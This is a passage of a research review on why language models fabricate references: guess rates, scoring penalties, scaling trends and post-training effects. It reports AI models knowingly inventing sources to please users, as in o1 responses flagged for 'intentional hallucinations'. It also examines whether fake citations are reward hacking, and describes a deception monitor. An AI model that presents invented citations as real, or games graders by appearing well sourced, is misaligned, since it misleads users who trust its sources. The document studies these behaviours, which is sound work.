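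To show that a model uses the signal, researchers would have to change the signal while the model is writing and see whether the model abstains more or less often. The neuron experiments couldn't show this, because they measured only whether each field was correct, and the required format had five fields for every reference, which left the model no natural way to indicate that information was missing. Obeso and colleagues did get a system to abstain, but a separate program did it by stopping the answer when the probe's score rose too high. They also report anecdotally that some models expressed uncertainty more readily when training a probe also changed the model. This could mean that the information was already there but had little influence on the answers.

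Some current models abstain without outside help. In the biomedical test by Topaz and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Haiku 4.5 declined some requests, stating that they could not supply reliable bibliographic details. If they declined mainly on passages for which they would otherwise have invented something, that would be good evidence that the models use information about their own memory. But a general habit of caution could produce the same statements. Researchers could test which explanation is right by requiring an answer on the declined passages and comparing the fabrication rate with the rate on the rest.

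This evidence makes it hard to attribute every invented reference to an inability to tell real references from invented ones, at least in the more capable models. Information in or around the model partly distinguishes the two, yet models often write the invented reference anyway. That fits indifference to whether the reference is real better than lying, but it also fits an honest mistake by a system that can recognise an invention only after producing it.

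### What would show a lie?

A lie, in the strict sense, is a statement that the speaker believes is false but presents as true in order to mislead. A model could lie about a reference by asserting that a work exists while believing that it doesn't, or by presenting a citation as remembered while having evidence that the citation is made up. The second is more realistic to look for, because a model could hardly know that no paper has a particular title.

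*Confidently Deceptive* (2026) describes a monitor that must rule out innocent explanations before it labels an answer deceptive. These include ordinary error, openly fictional content, an accidental mismatch between reasoning and answer, and a plan to deceive that the model considered but abandoned. If the evidence doesn't clearly favour deception, the monitor must not flag the answer. It also separates deception the model initiates from deception it was instructed to carry out. This distinction matters for references because a prompt can lead a model to invent them.

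The closest published evidence of lying comes from OpenAI's (2024) safety report for its o1 models, which write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. OpenAI had GPT-4o check the reasoning and answers in 102,443 o1-preview responses to artificial prompts for deception. GPT-4o classed 43 of them, or 0.04%, as "intentional hallucinations", in which the model made up information and its reasoning contained evidence that it was aware of this. Most of these were responses to requests for articles, websites, books or similar sources that the model could not check without internet access.

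The 0.04% figure is a share of all kinds of prompts. OpenAI doesn't report how many of them asked for sources, so the rate among those requests could be much higher. The figure also leaves out any invention that the model did not mention in its reasoning. OpenAI describes the monitor as rudimentary. It was 92% accurate on a small internal test set, which is little help in estimating how many of the 43 cases are genuine or how many others it missed.

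OpenAI also gives an example in which a user asks for papers and the model cites a 2018 article on X-ray optics that OpenAI could not find in a quick search. According to OpenAI, the reasoning suggests that the model knew it could not find references. However, the published extract replaces part of the reasoning with summaries, and the remaining text contains no statement that the model could not find references. It only introduces the list as "some papers and articles covering these aspects". Readers therefore can't check OpenAI's reading of the reasoning, which is the most important part of the example.

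Even a clear admission in a chain of thought would need careful interpretation, because OpenAI acknowledges that a chain of thought may not accurately reflect the process that produces the answer. A model might write "I will make up plausible examples" only because it is a likely continuation, and the sentence might have no effect on what follows. Once the sentence is written, though, the model can draw on it just as it can draw on the record of a failed search. OpenAI reports no case in which o1 tried to deceive users for any purpose other than satisfying their request, but a false claim made to please someone can still be a lie.

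For a better test, researchers could ask a model to list candidate references, rate how likely it is to have made up each one, and then, with those ratings in view, write a final answer for a reader who has asked for only real works. The instructions would allow it to give fewer references or none. The researchers would count the invented references that the model had rated as probably made up and then presented without a warning.

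One such case could be a slip. To rule that out, the researchers could repeat the test and edit the ratings before the final answer, marking some invented references as reliable and some real ones as made up. If the edits changed which references the model included or warned about, the ratings would be influencing its answers. Suppose the same model also presented more of the references it had rated as made up, again without a warning, when told that the reader could not check them. Those references would then be hard to explain as anything but lies.

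## How can a score separate dishonesty from ignorance?

A model's fabrication rate combines how often it has no real reference to give with how often it then invents one. Lacking a reference is mostly a matter of knowledge, while inventing one is closer to a matter of honesty. The guess rate tries to isolate the inventing. It is the number of fabricated responses divided by the number of fabricated responses plus abstentions. By simple arithmetic:

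fabrication rate = share of requests that get no real reference × guess rate

A model can lower its fabrication rate just by knowing more papers. In the biomedical test by Topaz and colleagues, GPT-3.5 Turbo fabricated 61.2% of its responses and the much newer GPT-5.5 only 14.5%. GPT-5.5 had a real reference far more often, but it declined only 0.2% of requests, and GPT-3.5 Turbo declined 0.1%. Both therefore had a guess rate of about 99%, meaning that when they didn't have a real reference, they almost always invented one.

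### Similar fabrication rates, different conduct

The table gives results for five of the 26 models. A reference counts as real if its title matches an existing paper, even if no identifier leads to that paper.

| Model | Real | Fabricated | Declined | Guess rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 37.7% | 10.2% | 52.1% | 16.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84.4% | 13.0% | 2.6% | 83.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 52.5% | 32.7% | 14.9% | 68.7% |
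| GPT-5.5 | 85.2% | 14.5% | 0.2% | 98.6% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 38.6% | 61.2% | 0.1% | 99.8% |

The fabrication rates of Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 4.5 differ by less than three percentage points. Opus gave no real reference for 62.3% of requests and invented a reference in about a sixth of those cases. Sonnet gave no real reference for only 15.6% but invented a reference in five-sixths of those cases. Three Claude models had the lowest guess rates in the table, and every other model in the test had a guess rate of about 98% or more.

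Someone who has just received a reference may care more about the share of answered requests that got a fabricated reference, which was 21.3% for Opus and 13.3% for Sonnet. Opus declines far more often, but a reference it gives is more likely to be fake.

### A penalty for inventing references

Another approach is to score each response. A real reference earns one point, an abstention earns nothing, and a fabricated reference loses *c* points. Suppose the model has a probability *p* of being right. Its expected score for giving the reference is:

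p − c × (1 − p)

The expected score for guessing is above zero, the score for abstaining, only if *p* is greater than *c*/(1 + *c*). With no penalty, any guess with some chance of being right is worth making. If *c* is 1, the model should answer only when it is more than 50% confident, and if *c* is 9, only when it is more than 90% confident.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes the same rule but starts from the threshold. The examiner chooses a confidence level *t* and deducts *t*/(1 − *t*) points for an error. (The paper gives a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 75%, but its formula gives 3.)

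For every 100 requests, Sonnet 4.5 would score 84.4 − 13.0*c* and Opus 4.8 would score 37.7 − 10.2*c*. With no penalty, the score is the number of real references, and Sonnet's is much higher. Sonnet still leads by 71.4 to 27.5 when *c* is 1. Opus overtakes it only when *c* exceeds about 16.7, a penalty at which a model should answer only if it is at least 94% confident. A score based mainly on accuracy therefore ranks Sonnet first, even though Opus ranks first on guess rate.

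When Opus overtakes Sonnet, both score about −132, whereas a model that declined every request would score zero. Once *c* passes about 6.5, declining everything would beat all 26 models. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) reports that even with a penalty of 1, a model that always abstained would rank fourth of 36 on its test of factual knowledge. The penalty score is a sensible way to choose a model if we know how much harm a fabricated reference does, but it still mixes knowledge with honesty.

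The crossover at 16.7 is also very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for Opus's fabrication rate runs from 6.3% to 14.4%. At the upper end, Opus would fabricate more than Sonnet and give fewer real references, so its score would never overtake Sonnet's. The crossover also depends on how the score treats real titles with bad identifiers. It would fall to about 15 if those references scored zero, and to about 5 if they counted as fabricated.

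Topaz and colleagues weren't running a test with penalties, so they gave the models no value of *c* to respond to. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* recommends stating the threshold in the prompt. Without a stated threshold, a model that answers when it is 50% confident and one that waits for 90% may both be following a reasonable policy, and the examiner's choice of penalty decides which one scores better. Researchers could also raise a stated threshold and check whether the model declines more often. If it doesn't, it either can't usefully estimate its own confidence or isn't acting on the estimate.

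### Refusals that hide knowledge

The guess rate treats every abstention as a case in which the model had no real reference. If the model could have given one, the denominator is too large and the guess rate is too low.

This error could be large. In the biomedical test, Claude Opus 4.6 almost never declined. It gave real references in 81.1% of responses and fabricated them in 18.5%. If a program replaced a random half of those responses with refusals, the fabrication rate would fall to about 9% and the guess rate would fall from 98% to about 16%. These figures are close to those for Opus 4.8, but the program would not have distinguished real references from invented ones.

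Opus 4.8 may well be choosing its refusals better than that, but the published totals can't settle the question.

If a model could have given a real reference for a share *k* of the declined requests, the corrected guess rate is:

fabricated / (fabricated + declined × (1 − k))

If *k* were one half for Opus 4.8, its guess rate would rise from 16% to 28%. We could estimate *k* with the test suggested earlier, which requires the model to answer on the passages it declined.

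Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) made this kind of comparison in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*. They gave GPT-4o 1,000 factual multiple-choice questions with four options each, first requiring an answer and then allowing it to abstain. Every question had a correct option, but in the second prompt they warned that some might not and advised caution.

GPT-4o answered 63.7% of the questions correctly when it had to choose an answer. When it could abstain, it answered 30.0% correctly and 13.4% incorrectly, and abstained on 56.6%. Abstaining therefore removed about 34 correct answers and 23 wrong ones per 100 questions, which improves its score only if *c* is above about 1.5. It was correct on 69.1% of the questions it chose to answer, compared with 63.7% when it had to answer them all, so its abstentions were only somewhat better than random ones.

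The usual formula gives GPT-4o a guess rate of 19%. But when GPT-4o had to choose an answer, it got only 36.3% of the questions wrong. If those were the questions it didn't know the answer to, it guessed on about 37% of them, nearly twice the rate from the formula.

In Kumaran and colleagues' account, a model abstains when its confidence falls below a separate threshold. They estimate that GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain at a confidence of about 77%, which would be the right threshold if *c* were about 3.3. When they altered the internal activity of Gemma 3 27B, a Google model, to raise or lower its confidence, its abstention rate ranged from 7.0% to 66.5%. About two-thirds of this effect came through the change in confidence rather than a change in the threshold.

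This is good evidence that confidence can influence whether a model abstains, at least when it is given the possible answers. It also shows why a low guess rate is hard to interpret. The model's confidence may be a good guide to whether its answers are correct, or the model may have a high threshold for answering and abstain often.

### How wording changes the result

Small changes in a prompt can greatly change how often a model abstains. Kumaran and colleagues told models to abstain whenever their confidence fell below a stated threshold. With the wording they had used for GPT-4o, Gemma abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%, and on about a third at higher thresholds. They then tried 20 paraphrases, and with 13 of them Gemma abstained more than 80% of the time at a threshold of 100%. A researcher who used only the original wording would have concluded that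 Gemma hardly ever abstains.

Wording also affects what a model appears to know. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, gave Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B factual questions in several equivalent wordings. Of the questions the models failed to answer correctly in the original wording, they answered 62% correctly under at least one other wording, instruction or setting. A model that invents a reference may therefore be able to recall a real one if asked differently. However, the models answered the typical question of this kind correctly in only about 15% of its rewordings, so some of these successes may have been luck.

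In the same study, persistent confident errors fell from 36% of these questions to 4% when the set of instructions included one inviting the model to say "I don't know". This drop overstates the gain in honesty because a question left the category if the model expressed uncertainty under even one of the conditions. The model could still have given a confident wrong answer under all the others.

Instructions to abstain can also reduce the number of correct answers. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) reports that such an instruction stopped GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini from answering without evidence, but both models also declined 10% of the questions they should have answered.

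Other prompts leave little room to abstain. When *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?* asked for exactly five references, the models supplied 4.9 to 5.0 on average, even when restricted to recent years for which they knew few papers. The guess rate under such prompts would be close to 100%, but partly because the models were following the instruction to give five. It is therefore weak evidence of what they would do if the prompt gave them an acceptable way to decline.

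### Questions with no correct reference

As models learn more of the literature, the guess rate depends on fewer cases. Only about 61 of GPT-5.5's 414 responses in the biomedical test lacked a real reference, and one of those was a refusal. If a model could give a real reference for 99% of requests, researchers would need about 10,000 requests to find 100 cases in which it had to choose between inventing a reference and abstaining. Opus 4.8's 382 responses come from at most 69 passages, so they provide less evidence than 382 independent responses would.

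Researchers can avoid this problem by asking for references that don't exist. Since no correct answer exists, a model that refuses can't be withholding one. Researchers must first check that the invented works are absent from the literature. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* used 300 such questions in a set that ranged from well-known works to nonexistent ones. Its author searched four databases for titles that differed from each invented one by only a few characters, and discarded any candidate with even a partial match. A program then compared meanings and discarded candidates too similar to a real paper. In a trial, the program caught all 30 near-duplicates but also rejected three of six pairs of papers that were merely related, so it tends to discard usable questions rather than let real works through.

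The study put the same questions to twelve open-weight models under four prompts. One prompt contained only the question. Another asked for at least two citations, and a third asked for at least three paragraphs but didn't mention sources. The last told the model to say so if it wasn't certain that a source existed, because uncertainty was better than a wrong citation. The table shows the percentage of answers that contained a fabricated reference.

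| Prompt | Questions about well-known works | Questions with no correct reference |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 16.2% | 55.0% |
| At least two citations | 44.9% | 60.8% |
| At least three paragraphs | 13.8% | 68.1% |
| Uncertainty permitted | 11.4% | 13.9% |

When the prompt allowed models to express uncertainty, their fabrication rate on unanswerable questions fell by about three-quarters. The same models could therefore have avoided many of the references they invented without that permission, so inability is unlikely to be the only reason they invent them.

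The models may not have known which references were invented. Across all questions, the share of answers with any citation fell from 67.7% to 31.9%, so the models may have become more cautious about citing in general. That share fell by only about 30% on questions about well-known works, which suggests the caution was at least partly selective. But the study doesn't report how many real references the models withheld. The effect also varied widely between models, so the pooled rates may describe few of them well.

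The request for a longer answer produced the highest fabrication rate on unanswerable questions, even though it did not mention sources. Researchers who compare guess rates should therefore keep both answer length and the wording about abstention similar.

Questions about nonexistent works imply that the works exist, so a model that supplies the missing details may be trusting the user's premise, as a person might, rather than deliberately claiming knowledge it lacks. The study describes any citation offered in reply to these questions as fabricated by construction, but its scoring checks whether each cited work exists. Checking is the better rule, because a model can honestly reply that it knows of no such paper and suggest a real one on a related subject.

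A model that refused every request would get a perfect score on questions where no reference exists, so these need to be mixed with requests for well-known works under the same prompt. Researchers could then report how often the model invents a reference when none exists and how often it declines to give one that it can supply when required to answer. Low rates on both would show that the model can tell the two situations apart and act on the difference.

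## Do larger and newer models fabricate fewer references?

Larger models usually fabricate fewer references than smaller models from the same developer. Newer models also usually do better than older ones, but there are exceptions, and one of the largest reported gains is doubtful. We can't infer much about honesty from either trend by itself, because better memory alone could explain both.

### Larger models

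Developers differ so much that comparing a large model from one with a small model from another is little help in judging the effect of size, so comparisons within one model family are more useful. Among the 13 models in *GhostCite*, fabrication rates ranged from 14.2% for DeepSeek to 94.9% for Tencent's Hunyuan.

In the biomedical test by Topaz and colleagues, when a developer had models of several sizes, the smallest gave the fewest verifiable references. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash gave them in 13.1% of responses and the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro in 34.6%. For Meta's Llama 4, the figures were 2.2% for Scout and 36.5% for the larger Maverick. For Alibaba's Qwen3, the figure rose from 0.9% with 8 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts during training) to 12.9% with 235 billion.

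The ranking can change if we count real titles, whether or not an identifier leads to the paper. By that count, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's small models, did better than the larger Claude Opus 4.8, because Opus declined about half of the requests.

*Where Fake Citations Are Made* compares two sizes of Qwen2.5, an older Alibaba model. When asked for 15 references, the 14-billion-parameter model got 29.1% of titles right and the 32-billion-parameter model got 40.2%. But the smaller model got 39.1% right when asked for only five. So a study that asked the smaller model for five references and the larger one for 15 could have found almost no effect of size.

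Naser's study allows two comparisons by size and two by generation. The table shows the percentage of citations that the pipeline counted as hallucinated at each cutoff.

| Comparison | Strict cutoff | Looser cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout to Maverick (larger) | 49.4 to 33.5 | 18.0 to 11.8 |
| GPT-5-nano to GPT-5-mini (larger) | 23.3 to 11.4 | 17.8 to 9.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini to GPT-5-mini (newer) | 45.3 to 11.4 | 16.7 to 9.3 |
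| Claude Haiku 3.5 to Haiku 4.5 (newer) | 48.8 to 56.8 | 19.2 to 22.8 |

The looser cutoff shrinks the gaps in all four comparisons but doesn't reverse any of them. GPT-5-mini's fabrication rate is 34 percentage points lower than GPT-4o-mini's at the stricter cutoff and seven points lower at the looser one. The smaller gap is probably closer to the truth, since the spot checks suggested that about 95% of the citations between the two cutoffs are real.

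### A problem with the GPT-5 figures

Even the smaller gap may not reflect what GPT-5-mini can recall. Each model in Naser's study answered 606 requests for at least eight papers from memory, and apparently another 606 requests to pick five papers from a supplied list. Following both instructions would have produced at least 4,848 citations from memory and 3,030 from the lists, or about 7,900 in total. Eight of the ten models gave between 6,802 and 8,952, but GPT-5-mini gave only 3,555 and GPT-5-nano 3,293.

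Naser suggests that OpenAI may have trained these two models to cite only when they are confident. However, if the models picked five papers from each list as instructed, only about 500 of GPT-5-mini's citations and 260 of GPT-5-nano's came from memory. Their low rates would then mostly reflect their ability to copy from a list. The titles they cited also overlap much more than those of most pairs of models (0.54 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.15 to 0.25), as expected if both drew mainly from the same lists. Copying would also help explain why the full-sized GPT-5 did so much worse in *GhostCite*.

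Naser doesn't report how many citations each model gave in each task, so this is only an inference. It can't be exactly right, because GPT-5-nano had 587 unmatched citations even at the looser cutoff, and only about 260 would have come from memory. Either some of its picks from the lists went unmatched, or it picked fewer than five per list. Still, the GPT-5 figures are weak evidence about the effect of size or generation.

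The other two comparisons are more reliable. Suppose we remove 3,030 picks from each model's total and assume that the looser cutoff matched all of them. The rates from memory are then about 27% for Scout and 19% for Maverick, and about 32% for Haiku 3.5 and 41% for Haiku 4.5.

### Newer models

OpenAI's models have clearly improved over a longer period. In 2023, Agrawal and colleagues found that GPT-3 invented 73.6% of the titles it gave, compared with 46.8% for GPT-4. In the biomedical test, GPT-5.5 fabricated references about a quarter as often as GPT-3.5 Turbo. Each study gave the two models compared here essentially the same task, so the improvement within each study is more reliable than any comparison between the studies.

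Claude Haiku is the main exception. Naser suggests that Anthropic may have made Haiku 4.5 more cautious in a way that didn't carry over to requests for citations, trained it on less bibliographic data, or not tested its ability to cite during development. Naser can't tell which explanation is right.

Haiku 4.5 may also have failed more often because it attempted less famous papers, even if it memorized just as many as Haiku 3.5. The real works it cited had a median of 362 citations, compared with 743 for Haiku 3.5. The prompt may have put Haiku 4.5 at a disadvantage too. It declined some of the biomedical requests, but Naser's instruction to list at least eight papers discouraged that.

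The newest model in the biomedical test dates from May 2026. Later models don't appear to have been tested in a similar way on references to papers, but some have been tested on references to legislation. In *NitiBench+*, Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot (2026) gave 33 models 500 questions based on Thai court decisions and checked whether the sections of Thai law that the models cited exist. Without a search tool, Claude Fable 5.1 cited 6,157 sections, all of them real. Claude Fable 5.2 made up one of its 4,940 citations, and Gemini 4 Argon made up one of its 3,692. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Terra each made up 0.2%. The five worst models, all with openly available weights, made up between 23.8% and 53.0%.

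These rates are very low, but they don't show that the same models have stopped inventing papers. Statutes are much easier to cite than papers because there are far fewer of them and their sections are numbered in order. Thailand's Civil and Commercial Code has more than 1,700 sections, so a model that guessed a number in that range would usually name a real one, whereas an invented title almost never matches a real paper.

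Akarajaradwong and colleagues also compared the cited sections with those the court had relied on, using a score from 0 to 1 that penalises both omissions and extra sections. From memory, no model scored above 0.60. Some of the extra sections were relevant law that the court hadn't needed, but a model can still cite the wrong provisions when its fabrication rate is near zero.

### The same models in two studies

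Results for Llama 4 differ widely between the two 2026 studies. Scout gave a verifiable reference in 2.2% of responses in the biomedical test, while 50.6% of its citations in Naser's study were confirmed matches. For Maverick, the figures were 36.5% and 66.5%.

The biomedical results and Naser's probably differ mainly because the tasks were different. Each biomedical passage called for a specific and often obscure paper, while Naser asked about broad topics, so a model could name the papers it remembered best. The biomedical test also required a working identifier, and Naser's totals probably include papers copied from a list.

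The difference between the models also depends on the task. Maverick's success rate was about 17 times Scout's in the biomedical test but 1.3 times in Naser's study. This would make sense if both models have memorized the famous papers in a field but only the larger one has memorized many of the others. Size would then appear to matter less in a test that accepts famous papers than in one that requires obscure ones.

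### What else changes with size and age

*An Expert-grounded benchmark of General Purpose LLMs in LCA* (2025), which covers life-cycle assessment (estimating a product's environmental effects), found generally lower fabrication rates in larger models. Its explanation is that more parameters give a model more room to store rare facts such as titles. The paper's evidence is thin. Reviewers found no invented citations from several models, but there were so few citations that the true rates could have been almost 10%.

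How much a model can store may depend on its total number of parameters, even if it uses only some of them at a time. Scout and Maverick both use about 17 billion parameters for each piece of text, but Scout has about 109 billion in total and Maverick about 400 billion. But larger models don't always invent fewer references. Agrawal and colleagues found that the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 invented 68.3% of titles, the 13-billion version 76.7% and the 70-billion version 66.2%. The difference between the smallest and largest models is small enough to be due to chance.

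Differences in training data complicate comparisons between model generations. A newer model has usually been trained on more recent papers and on more text that cites older ones. Topaz and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate this effect from an improvement in the model itself. Naser's request for advances from 2020 to 2025 would particularly favour models with later training data.

Post-training can also change the fabrication rate without changing a model's size. In the Thai test, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano invented 44.3% of the sections it cited. SEA-LION v4.8, which another group made by training the same model further, invented 24.4%. To isolate this effect for references to papers, researchers need to compare versions of one base model, as *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* does.

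Willingness to abstain matters most for honesty, but a newer model that abstains more often can look more knowledgeable than it is. In the biomedical test, Claude Opus 4.8 had a lower overall fabrication rate than the older Opus 4.6 because it declined more requests. Among the requests each model answered, Opus 4.8 had a slightly higher fabrication rate, at 21.3% compared with 18.6%.

Larger models do not consistently abstain more often. *PhantomBench* (Jung and Gonen, 2026) asked models about plausible names of things that don't exist, such as a conference called "Methods in Intelligent Human". When asked what such a name referred to, the Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters answered 31% of the time, the one with 14 billion 10%, and the one with 32 billion 24%. Llama 3's rate rose from 8% with 8 billion parameters to 24% with 70 billion.

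These results don't isolate size either. Alibaba trained the smaller Qwen3 models partly to imitate larger ones, but it used a different sequence of post-training for the 32-billion-parameter model. That could explain why the trend reversed at that size. Even so, the Llama result shows that a model with more capacity for storing facts can be worse at detecting when it lacks the relevant ones.

*Refusing the Impossible* (2026) describes a similar pattern in programming, where models sometimes recommend software packages that don't exist. Like fabricated references, these packages have plausible names, and anyone can check a registry to see whether they exist. When requests involved nonexistent packages in two programming ecosystems, the smallest models fabricated every time and the largest did so 85% of the time. Size helped much more with requests that were impossible in theory, where the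 rate fell from 84% to 32%. A model can work out that a task is impossible in theory, but it can't tell by reasoning alone whether a package exists.

### Why there is no scaling curve

For some abilities, researchers can plot performance against model size and predict how a larger model will do. Doing the same for fabricated references would require models of several sizes with the same training data and post-training, all tested with the same prompts. Published comparisons mostly involve two or three models per family, and developers often don't disclose the sizes of proprietary models. Naser acknowledges that two pairs are too few to fit a curve.

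The available results also suggest that the improvement with size varies widely between model families. In the biomedical test, a 29-fold increase in Qwen3's size raised the share of verifiable references by 12 percentage points, while a less than fourfold increase in Llama 4's size raised it by 34 points. For Llama 2, a tenfold increase reduced the fabrication rate by only two points. These families differ in much more than size, so fitting one line to all of their results would have little meaning.

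A better experiment would use models whose training text is public. Researchers could count how often each paper appears in that text, train models of several sizes on it, and measure how many mentions each size needs before it can reproduce a paper's title. They could then ask the same models about invented papers, where memorizing more papers doesn't help, and see whether larger models abstain more often.

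## Does training teach models to fabricate references?

A base model, trained only to predict text, rarely cites anything. Post-training, the later stages that turn it into an assistant, makes it cite far more often, and many of the references it then gives are fabricated. This could be because training rewards answers that look well sourced, or because the model is just following requests for sources. No experiment on references seems to have distinguished between these explanations.

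### Rare facts in the training text

*Why Language Models Hallucinate*, the best-known theoretical account, argues that base models will make errors about rare facts even if they are trained on error-free text, and that these errors persist after post-training because the usual tests reward guessing.

Birthdays are its main example. No rule connects a name with a date, so a model can learn a birthday only from text that states it. If its training text leaves the birthday out, the right date looks no more plausible than the 364 wrong ones. The model could avoid the error by answering "I don't know", but people seldom write that, so a model that imitates their writing will usually give a date.

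We can estimate how many facts are missing by counting those that appear exactly once, an idea that goes back to Alan Turing. If 20% of the sightings in a bird survey are of species seen only once, roughly 20% of future sightings will be of species not yet seen. Likewise, if 20% of the birthday statements in a training text are the only mention of someone's birthday, about 20% of future birthday statements will be about people whose birthdays aren't in the text.

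The paper turns this into a lower bound, which holds with at least 99% probability:

error rate ≥ s − 2/w − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here *s* is the share of training statements that are each the only one of their kind, *w* is the number of wrong answers to each question, and *N* is the number of training statements. The last term, *δ*, measures miscalibration, which is how far the model's probabilities are from the true frequencies.

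Suppose the text contains 100 million birthday statements, and 20 million of them are the only mention of that birthday. Then *s* is 0.20, 2/*w* is about 0.005, and the third term is about 0.015. A perfectly calibrated model will get at least 18% of birthdays wrong. With only a million statements, the third term grows to 0.118 and the minimum error rate falls to about 8%.

Training a model to predict text pushes *δ* towards zero, so the bound applies most strongly to base models. It need not constrain a model after post-training. A system that looked up answers in a fixed list and otherwise replied "I don't know" would never hallucinate, but it would predict ordinary text very poorly.

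No rule determines a paper's title, just as none determines a birthday, but Kalai and Vempala (2023) point out in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, which presents an earlier version of the theory, that few titles are this rare. Authors want people to find their work, so even an uncited paper usually appears on CVs, university websites and several indexes. Kalai and Vempala conclude that it is not statistically necessary for models to invent titles, except perhaps those of very recent papers. They suggest that models may instead invent titles because they lack the capacity to store every title along with everything else.

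The link between a particular claim and its source may well appear only once in the training data. But a model that hadn't learned this link could still cite a real paper that didn't support the claim, so it wouldn't have to make up a title.

The newer paper has a more general result that could apply to models with limited capacity. A base model's error rate is at least roughly twice the rate at which it would confuse valid and invalid statements if used as a classifier. A model too small to distinguish real titles from invented ones would therefore generate some invented titles. This is consistent with the lower fabrication rates of most larger models, but the result doesn't include a figure for references.

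### Tests that reward guessing

Post-training could teach models to admit what they don't know. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* argues that most tests discourage this, because they give a point for a correct answer and nothing for an error or an abstention. It examines ten popular benchmarks. Nine give no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth may score that response lower than an answer containing errors. A model that always guesses will outscore one that has the same knowledge but admits uncertainty. Adding a few tests for hallucination won't change this as long as the main ones reward guessing.

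This argument is weaker for references than for birthdays. A random date has a 1-in-365 chance of being right, whereas an invented title almost never matches a real paper. A grader who looked up every reference would give almost no points for inventing them. Models would have to learn to fabricate references from graders who don't check, or from a general habit of answering that they pick up on other questions.

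### From base model to assistant

Zain Naboulsi looked for signs of the first of these incentives in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, the study mentioned earlier that asked about nonexistent works. Reward hacking means scoring well on a stand-in for a goal while doing worse on the goal itself. In this case, a model would score well by giving answers that look sourced but aren't. Naboulsi preregistered the study, publishing the predictions and planned analyses before collecting any answers.

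The 900 questions cover US federal case law, scientific papers and medicine. Each field has 100 questions about well-known works, 100 about obscure ones (mostly with 2 to 49 citations), and 100 for which no correct reference exists. Naboulsi tested three families of open-weight models on them, each saved at four points in training: as the base model, after learning to imitate example answers, after preference training, and at final release. Each of the twelve versions answered every question under four different prompts, for a total of 43,200 answers.

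An answer counted as fabricated if it contained at least one fabricated reference, so an answer with no references counted as not fabricated. The table shows the percentage of answers that cited anything, followed by the percentage with a fabricated reference.

| Family | Base | After imitation | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 13B | 5.3 / 3.3 | 54.9 / 34.1 | 76.1 / 49.4 | 76.3 / 48.9 |
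| Tülu 3 8B | 21.3 / 9.4 | 61.5 / 35.6 | 79.8 / 51.1 | 80.3 / 52.8 |
| Tülu 3 70B | 18.7 / 9.0 | 66.6 / 28.5 | 84.1 / 40.7 | 84.2 / 40.7 |

Naboulsi's headline figure, a rise from 4.8% to 56.7%, is a statistical estimate for questions about obscure works only, although the abstract describes it as an overall rise. The average over all questions in the table rises from about 7% to 47%, which is still a very large increase.

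Much of this rise comes from models citing more often. Dividing the second figure in each cell by the first gives the share of citing answers that contained a fabrication. From the start to the end of post-training, this share stayed at about 48% for Tülu 3 70B and a little over 60% for OLMo 2. Only Tülu 3 8B clearly got worse, going from 44% to 66%, perhaps partly because it gave more references per answer. The comparison is imperfect because base models may cite mainly on different questions, but it suggests that they were no more careful when they did cite.

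Most of the increase had already happened by the end of the imitation stage, in which a model copies example answers and receives no reward for its own. Preference training added another 12 to 16 points, and the last stage added almost nothing. Rewards could still have contributed indirectly to the first increase, because developers often take example answers from other models that were trained with rewards.

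### A prediction that failed

Naboulsi predicted that the rise in fabrication would be steepest for obscure works, because rewards, if they are responsible, should increase fabrication most where a real answer exists but is hard to recall. A model that fabricates only because it can't remember should behave much the same on obscure and nonexistent works, since it is unlikely to remember either.

Fabrication rose at about the same rate for obscure works as for well-known ones, and the small difference could easily have been due to chance. At first, this result was hard to interpret because Naboulsi had tested only 12 of the 23 planned versions, which lowered the chance of detecting an effect of the expected size from 97.5% to 73%.

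After noticing this, Naboulsi added three more of the planned models, under a rule fixed before collecting their answers. This raised the chance of detecting the effect, if it existed, to 83%. Naboulsi still didn't find it, and the estimate was now slightly in the opposite direction.

The failed prediction counts against the idea that models learn to fabricate specifically when a question is hard. It is weaker evidence against the idea that training rewards citing in general, because a grader who likes references and doesn't check them would reward them on every kind of question. That would produce a broad rise like the one Naboulsi found.

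### Asking for citations

The clearest result comes from changing the prompt while keeping each model the same. The table gives Naboulsi's estimates of how often answers contained a fabricated reference.

| Models | Question only | Prompt asks for at least two citations | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base, original 12 versions | 9.0% | 0.8% | −8.3 points |
| Post-trained, original 12 versions | 34.2% | 73.7% | +39.5 points |
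| Base, all 15 versions | 11.9% | 10.1% | −1.8 points |
| Post-trained, all 15 versions | 35.2% | 74.9% | +39.8 points |

The gap between the two changes (the interaction) was 47.8 points for the original versions and 41.5 for all fifteen, and it appeared in all three fields.

When the prompt asked for citations, the three original base models mostly stopped citing altogether, so the fall for base models is not a sign of honesty. The fourth, Qwen2.5-72B, behaved like an assistant, and its fabrication rate rose from 47.8% to 71.7%. Naboulsi doesn't know why, but one possible explanation is that developers sometimes include question-and-answer examples in the text they use to train base models.

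A request for citations might also increase fabrication just by making answers longer. To test this, Naboulsi used the prompt that only asked for a longer answer. The post-trained models fabricated references in 45.5% of their answers to that prompt and 73.8% of their answers to the prompt that asked for citations, so length explains only part of the increase.

The number of references explains more of the interaction. When Naboulsi adjusted for how many references each answer gave, the interaction's odds ratio across all fifteen versions fell from 6.75 to 2.28, where 1 would mean no interaction. This adjustment doesn't fully separate a tendency to cite more from a tendency to invent references, because the request itself causes models to cite more. An answer with more references also has more chances to include a fabricated one.

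### A signal inside one model

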